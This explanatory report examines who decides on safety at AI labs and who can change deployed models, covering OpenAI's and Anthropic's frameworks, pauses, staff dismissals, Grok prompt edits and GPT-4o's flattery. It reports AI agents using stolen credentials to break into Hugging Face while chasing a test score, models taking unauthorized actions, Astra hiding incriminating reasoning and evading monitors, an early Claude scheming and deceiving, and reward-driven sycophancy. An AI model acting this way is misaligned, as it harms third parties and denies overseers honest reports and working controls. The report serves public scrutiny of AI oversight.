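It is less clear than it was who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff handle separate subjects. This may bring in more expertise, but someone still has to notice dangers that fall between those subjects.

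The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions, demand reports and use its contractual power to halt a release. The board can reverse his decisions. If he rejects the advisory group's advice, the framework gives the group no formal way to appeal to the committee. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

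At Anthropic, the final decision has rested with the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of the policy required them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a release that needed their decision. The first two responsible scaling officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders. A co-founder can probably disagree with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, more safely than an ordinary employee could, but also has much more money at stake in the release.

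Anthropic now puts the evidence about a model's risks in Risk Reports. Since version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The trust also gets regular briefings. The trustees can therefore learn about a model from someone other than management, but they still cannot stop its release.

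Even with good evidence, the answer may be a matter of judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If Heron came just as close to a threshold, the outcome could depend on who made the assessment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

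The other three companies' 2025 frameworks were less specific about who decides. The table describes those versions, which the companies are free to replace.

| Company | Framework | Who decides on a release | What else it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | An "appropriate" corporate governance body | A written safety case for models that reach a critical capability, including before large-scale internal use of some that could speed up AI research |
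| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Senior decision-makers | Stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be reduced |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Left open | Numerical limits on how often a model answers dangerous requests; employees responsible for particular risks |

xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, since the model either exceeds them or does not. But xAI chooses the test questions, and Heron could pass while being dangerous in a way that none of them covered.

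### Exceptions and amendments

OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's, which is very easy if the competitor has almost none. In that case, protection depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk.

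The people a framework binds can also change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and advises the chief executive, who decides. For important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, the board committee gets a presentation "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the board, which includes chief executive Dario Amodei, decided on changes that he and the responsible scaling officer proposed, after consulting the trust.

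Anthropic revised its framework four times in the 134 days after the February rewrite. Some revisions were clarifications, and one gave the trust more power, but another changed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did not revise its Preparedness Framework even as Astra approached the framework's Critical level. Frequent revisions make it hard to hold a company to its promises, but a framework that goes unrevised may have no standard for a new model.

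California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking written promises, it also gives them a reason to promise less or to use vaguer wording.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern that process.

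The study scored companies' governance on whether they named an owner for each important risk, had a management risk committee that met regularly, and had written rules for go/no-go decisions. It also assessed whether they had people assigned to challenge those decisions, internal audits and board oversight. The median governance score was 20 percent. A company that matched the best of the other eleven on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so a lack of known solutions cannot fully explain the low scores.

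Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. Only Anthropic described a role like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75 percent on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven companies scored zero for internal audits. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

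Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had published, so a company with a careful but unpublished process could score badly. Companies also got credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. A company could score well by naming a risk officer, even one who approves every release, or lose points because the person who objects most effectively has no official title. Depending on the weights, a strict rule against releasing Heron could count for less in the total than several minor procedures.

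A score also applies only to the version the study examined. Anthropic's 34 percent was for a framework it replaced the following February.

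## Have safety teams been able to stop a decision?

A safety framework usually gives safety staff the right to test a model and recommend a delay. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work for weeks on safety grounds, but mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's safety staff had much less success in 2023 and 2024, when they asked for computing power and time.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

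In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then still a board member, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, for use over the four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was entitled to 20, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company's use later grew to 200 units a year, the team's 5 would have been 2.5 percent of the total.

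Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

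The public promise made to the team included no schedule and no way to appeal a refusal. An executive can refuse a request for chips because he thinks another project needs them more that week, without disputing any safety finding.

The issue with the release of GPT-4o, also in May 2024, was time. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, had about a week to finish its tests before a launch date that executives had already chosen. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The tests put the model below the level that would have blocked its release, so it is unknown what the company would have done if the result had been bad with only a few days left before launch.

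### After the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They used stolen credentials to access Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for the task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents were trying to score well and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

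A veto would not have helped OpenAI's safety staff here, because they did not know what was happening. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on models that staff were using internally and on the largest runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

Once OpenAI understood the break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

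OpenAI has not identified who ordered these pauses. Altman defended them in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, saying, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." The company described its new approach as extending beyond its Preparedness Framework, so its leaders probably chose the pause without a rule requiring it. The decision followed a break-in at another company. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time, according to Nolan.

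### The halt to Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown was required by the Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt in development at the Critical level. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, and an official there said it did so voluntarily.

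OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Some training and testing already met the rules and continued. On August 18, many workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The company's announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), does not say who made the decision. Because the Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, Altman or his delegate probably ordered the halt on its recommendation. No account mentions an executive who wanted to carry on, so the halt cannot show whether the group would have prevailed over an executive who objected.

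OpenAI ended the halt on its own judgment too, and released Astra 27 days after announcing it. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

Part of the case for release came from tests that tempted a model to attack the systems around it when it was stuck on a very hard task. According to OpenAI, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests run without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the document's discussion of these limits and added that a lack of observed failures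 does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A careful person could have asked for more time after seeing these results. OpenAI has not said whether any of its safety staff had asked for it.

### Who was left to advise

OpenAI was reorganizing its safety staff during the same weeks. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of that month, which OpenAI denies. The company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, according to The Next Web, which relayed the report.

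Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job and that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her article. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the senior staff who now divide the work still form a team.

The finding on Astra came about a week after the reported breakup, so OpenAI was still running the tests and its leaders were still willing to act quickly on the results. The reorganization could matter more in a slower dispute. Safety staff inside a research department may hear about a training run earlier, but they may also answer to someone whose main job is to get the model built.

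### Pauses and limited releases elsewhere

Anthropic paused some of its training without telling the public at the time. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was still under way or had just ended when Anthropic gave that reassurance.

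Anthropic paused some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Those teams had to meet security "exit criteria" before resuming. But in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so no published rule required it to stop, and it has not said who made the decision.

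Other cases concern releases. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The pause Dario Amodei announced on November 30 concerned general releases.

In the summer of 2025, Altman twice delayed an OpenAI model whose weights the company planned to publish. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, he wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall published weights. Staff then tried to make the model dangerous through further training, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that it stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI released it on August 5. The same month, Google DeepMind limited Genie 3, which generates interactive virtual worlds, to a small group of academics and creators, partly to learn about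 its risks.

Safety staff may well have argued for every one of these decisions, but where a decision was attributed to anyone, it was to an executive or a product manager. Stopping when the chief executive agrees with the safety staff doesn't guarantee that a company would stop if he disagreed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that develops AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

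### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

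Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the decline in monitorability that the Astra system card reported. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. By their account, he discussed this work with OpenAI directors and senior executives and understood that they supported it.

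OpenAI first said that the three dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it published no details. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

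Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him, but not in writing, that the company was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

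Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking material to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about the techniques behind Astra. They also mentioned a rumor that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

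Neither side disputes that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. The public does not know what he told METR or whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI has the documents that would settle the question, but publishing them might reveal the information it says it is protecting. The researchers base their suspicion about OpenAI's motive on the timing and the work they did. They could be right, but their letter offers no direct evidence. There is also no published evidence for OpenAI's claim that it found clear violations.

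Korbak and colleagues published their letter on October 8, addressing it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to honor Altman's promise of ongoing access for outside evaluators, stop developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and set written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. The public reply came the next day from the company's press account, not from any of the three bodies. OpenAI's November pilot for outside evaluators only partly met their first request.

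The law probably does not protect the fired employees. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report problems inside their company, but not those who give information to private organizations. He added that this did not make the dismissals right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers.

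Even if OpenAI was justified, its silence about the details could discourage other safety staff. Suppose an employee with $1 million in unvested shares thinks a borderline message to an outside evaluator carries a 3 percent risk of dismissal. Sending it would cost her $30,000 on average and earn her nothing. If she knew exactly what the company allowed, the risk on a permitted message would be close to zero.

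OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access for their investigation, which outsiders criticized as too short. Evaluators with so little time depend heavily on employees who can tell them where to look. This matters to safety staff who cannot stop a decision themselves, because an outside evaluator may be the only other person who can confirm their objection.

### What safety staff can stop themselves

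Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff have had some power to stop individual activities, and Anthropic has automated part of the same job.

| Kind of stop | What it stops | What sets it off | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-call pause at OpenAI | One suspicious activity | A top-priority alert that staff cannot rule out as false within 30 minutes | Safety, security and research staff |
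| Automatic block at Anthropic | One task | Software detects an apparent attempt to escape or exploit the test environment | The software, which then alerts a person |
| Alignment tests at OpenAI | Internal use of a new Astra model | The model has not yet passed | Not disclosed |
| Companywide halt | Large training runs or a release | An incident, or evidence of a dangerous ability | Executives, in the cases where anyone has said |

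Nolan describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but OpenAI says it expects the three teams to pause the activity. The difference matters because a person on call might hesitate to interrupt an expensive run overnight. But the instruction also protects that person, who can point to a rule instead of having to persuade anyone that the danger is real.

The alignment tests may prove more important. OpenAI calls them "blocking", which means that internal use cannot begin until the model passes. Safety staff therefore do not have to persuade an executive to stop, because anyone who wants to go ahead needs a passing result or a waiver. This helps safety staff only if they choose the tests and the pass mark, and OpenAI has not published who does.

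Safety staff cannot use any of these powers to stop a release that the chief executive wants. A paused task can resume the same afternoon, and passing an alignment test does not determine whether the model should be released to the public.

### How much the lack of public vetoes proves

None of the cases above shows safety staff overruling an executive, but the most effective objections may leave no public trace. For example, a research lead who expects the Safety Advisory Group to reject a model can retrain it before the group meets. An executive persuaded by a warning can move an unannounced launch date.

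Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, gives a rare view of this stage, which the public would not otherwise have seen. Apollo Research, an outside group that Balesni helped found, tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic fixed many of the problems in later versions and released one of those. Anthropic's staff had also found related faults, so Apollo's findings may not have been the only reason for the fixes.

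Suppose that safety staff with real influence would publicly veto a decision once in ten years, because they settle nearly everything in private, and that staff with no influence would do so once in fifty. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of real influence only from 50 percent to about 48 percent after a year without a public veto, and to about 44 percent after three years. If five similar companies all went three years without one, the chance would fall to about 22 percent, so a long silence across the industry is some evidence that safety staff lack influence. These rates are guesses, and the results depend on them.

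The public record also omits disputes that safety staff lose in private. Employees whose advice management ignores may stop giving it, or they may leave and say nothing. The Superalignment team's treatment became public because its leaders resigned and people who knew its work talked to a reporter. If management refuses a request for chips and everyone stays, outsiders can't tell that anyone made the request.

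Resignations and delays are better evidence than the lack of vetoes, though they have other possible causes. A record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended for each model, and what the chief executive then did, would be better still. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so a large part of that record should exist.

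## Who can change how a deployed model behaves?

After releasing a model, the developer can keep changing how it behaves, often without announcing the changes. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### Five routes to a change

A developer can retrain the model, edit its system prompt, change what it looks up, adjust the filters around it, or send requests to a different model. The figures below are typical, and those for filters and routing are rough because companies rarely describe how they manage them.

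| Route | Time to reach users | Who can usually do it | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Weeks or months for a new version, about a day to go back to an old one | A team, with chips from whoever allocates them | A new version name or release notes, if the company publishes any |
| System prompt | Minutes | One person with production access, plus a reviewer if the company enforces review | The text, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it |
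| Retrieved content | Immediate | Anyone who can post something the model will find | The sources, if the product lists them |
| Filters | Minutes to adjust one, days or more to build one | A small team | Requests that used to work and now fail |
| Routing between models | Minutes | One or a few engineers | Nothing, unless the product names the model that answered |

*Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains why retraining is slow. The company writes down the values it wants, staff and AI systems turn that document into thousands of example questions and answers, and the model trains on them. So many people take part that nobody could easily slip in a change.

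Retrieved content is the one route that requires no action by an employee. When a chatbot searches the web, it works from whatever it finds. In July 2025, xAI discovered that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched for one and answered "MechaHitler", a joke about a scandal from the previous week. When a user asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said. According to xAI, nobody had told Grok to copy its owner's opinions. The software developer Simon Willison found that xAI had fixed the problem by adding a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

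A company can replace a model entirely by routing requests to a different one. In October 2026 Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A person using a product with Grok's name may therefore get an answer from a competitor's model, trained to behave as Anthropic wanted.

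### Why the system prompt is the easiest place to interfere

An edit to the system prompt takes effect with the next conversation, needs no chips or training data, and can be undone by deleting the new line. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

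The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, to measure the effect of the instructions alone, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, 2025, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a prompt cannot override everything a model learned in training. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

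Prompt edits are also crude, which makes them easier to catch. In 2024 Google's image generator produced black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt included an instruction to vary the gender and ethnicity of people in its pictures. The prompt also included an instruction not to reveal this.

Users usually have to infer a system prompt edit from odd behavior. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only Anthropic and xAI, of eight developers, published their system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, but Willison noticed that the published text left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

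### Two "unauthorized" changes to Grok

In February 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok who spread the most misinformation there. The reasoning Grok displayed with its answer referred to an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that the employee thought it would help, that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. In a post he later deleted, he added that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. If so, xAI either had no review for prompt changes that month or did not enforce it.

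The second case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. South African courts and officials have rejected the claim that the country's white farmers are victims of genocide, but Musk and Trump were both promoting it at the time.

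xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that the change broke xAI's policies and that someone had circumvented the company's existing code review, the step in which a colleague approves a change before it goes live. So by May xAI did have a review process for prompts, and at least one person could get around it.

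xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock, as The Decoder reported.

xAI did not publish the text of the instruction. When users asked Grok for it, Grok produced a paragraph telling it to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this even in unrelated answers. That fits what users saw, but chatbots often invent such details. Some people suggested that the instruction came through a separate tool, but xAI's statement says it came through the prompt.

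### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised to fix it. Over the July 4 weekend xAI added instructions to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

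On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, used an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the account offline that day. Musk said this happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI apologized three days later and gave a more technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds into the Grok account had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's staff ran experiments to find which lines mattered. They blamed one saying that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third telling it to be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

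That account is plausible, and it fits Musk's remark about compliance. But it leaves open whether the instructions xAI had deliberately added a few days earlier made things worse, and experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's instructions probably played a part. A week after the incident, xAI restored a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, so it either thought that instruction was harmless or accepted the risk.

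Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed that September, has given a third version. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that the replies came from clumsy instructions meant to overcome a possible bias in the model, that Kim had warned about this bias, and that fixing it required better training. The allegation is plausible because editing a prompt would have been much quicker than retraining, but no court has tested it. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

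### Did xAI keep its three promises?

xAI did publish its prompts. By November 2025 its GitHub page held instructions for several versions of Grok and for the account on X. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people, which xAI itself had blamed in July, appeared nowhere in the published history. Staff were updating the page by hand, so the public saw what someone remembered to upload. He suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

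The uploads then appear to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page showed the last change as six months old. xAI may not have edited the prompt since then, but it had changed it several times in July 2025 alone.

Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI added the promised checks. The July failure came from a code update, and a rule covering only prompt edits might not have applied to it. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update.

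Any monitoring was slow. xAI says the July update was live for 16 hours, from about 11 p.m. to about 3 p.m. the next day. Staff noticed the bad replies in the morning and began investigating immediately, but the account kept posting into the afternoon. Either nobody was watching overnight, or the people watching could not switch Grok off.

### Sexualized images in 2026

Around the end of 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of three victims, reports this estimate.

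KEYT reported that the Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" on January 2, 2026, and said xAI was urgently fixing them. A week later, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). xAI did not announce until January 14 that it had blocked everyone on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

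xAI turned the feature off for most users on January 9, so it could have turned it off for everyone while it built a reliable image filter, which may take days. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit images on the platform. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

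In this case, xAI did not blame a rogue employee. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, reports that xAI rolled back its guardrails on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. Lieff Cabraser's lawsuit alleges that the system prompt told Grok to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl", and that Musk personally promoted the undressing feature. If these accounts are right, Grok's behavior resulted from decisions by people with the authority to make them.

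### What does "unauthorized" mean when everyone knows what the owner wants?

xAI's statement of May 2025 was about procedure. It said that somebody had bypassed review and broken company policy, which would be true whether the person was defying management, guessing at what Musk would like, or acting on a quiet word from someone senior. None of the public evidence settles which it was.

Musk plausibly did not order the May change. He controls xAI, so he could have had the prompt edited openly, as xAI did in July after he complained about Grok's politics. He would have gained little by having someone slip in an instruction at 3:15 a.m. The change also embarrassed xAI, which quickly reversed it.

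The second possibility, that an employee guessed what Musk wanted, is harder to dismiss. Musk complains about Grok's answers in public, where his staff can read them. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer later became low fertility rates, one of his regular themes (WUSF, 2025). An employee who saw this might expect that a similar edit would please him and that the worst outcome would be a public scolding. The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, and the May one promoted a claim he was making. Under Aghion and Tirole's test, which considers whom decisions tend to suit, both edits point toward Musk, though neither shows that he knew.

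Two former employees, both speaking anonymously, described a company where such guessing would be natural. One said the way to survive was "shutting up and doing what Elon wants", according to The Decoder. The other said Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

Kim's complaint, by contrast, claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, ignored him. It says Musk had to step in around August 2025 after Ba misdescribed a model to avoid tests that European law required. In September, it says, Musk told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and Ba could not. Three days later Ba dismissed Kim, who wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply. Most of the safety team then left, according to the complaint.

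Musk may well have wanted both more testing and fewer restrictions. If Kim is right, Musk was relying on a subordinate to tell him how xAI tested its models, even though nobody can outvote him.

| Episode | Established | Alleged or suspected | What xAI has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Grok had an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which xAI attributed to one employee | The employee was trying to please Musk | The employee's name, and how prompt review worked at the time |
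| May 2025 | Someone changed the prompt, and xAI says they bypassed review | Musk's views inspired the change | The text, the person, the method, and any discipline |
| July 2025 | xAI added "politically incorrect" instructions on purpose; it says a code update restored others by accident | The deliberate instructions contributed | Who wrote the old instructions and who approved the update |
| Images, 2025–26 | Grok undressed real people, and xAI restricted it in stages | Managers ignored warnings, and Musk wanted fewer limits | Who decided to loosen the safeguards |

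Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted at the time that xAI had not said what happened to the staff responsible, so other employees could not tell how seriously the company took the breach.

Grok embarrassed its owner, Elon Musk, again in November 2025 with posts calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" (wording questions to provoke a bad answer), and xAI deleted many of the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

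### A change that OpenAI approved

In April 2025 OpenAI followed its own process and still released a version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw. The update made the model flatter users, agree with their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's own account is the main source for what happened inside the company.

The flattery problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

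Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The two tie when approval counts for a third, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

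Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, had experts chat with the model, and gave it to a small group of users to compare with the old version. The test results looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of the experts said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

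OpenAI then went with the numbers over the testers' doubts and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users felt pleased, and they had no veto. In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" decided and does not name anyone.

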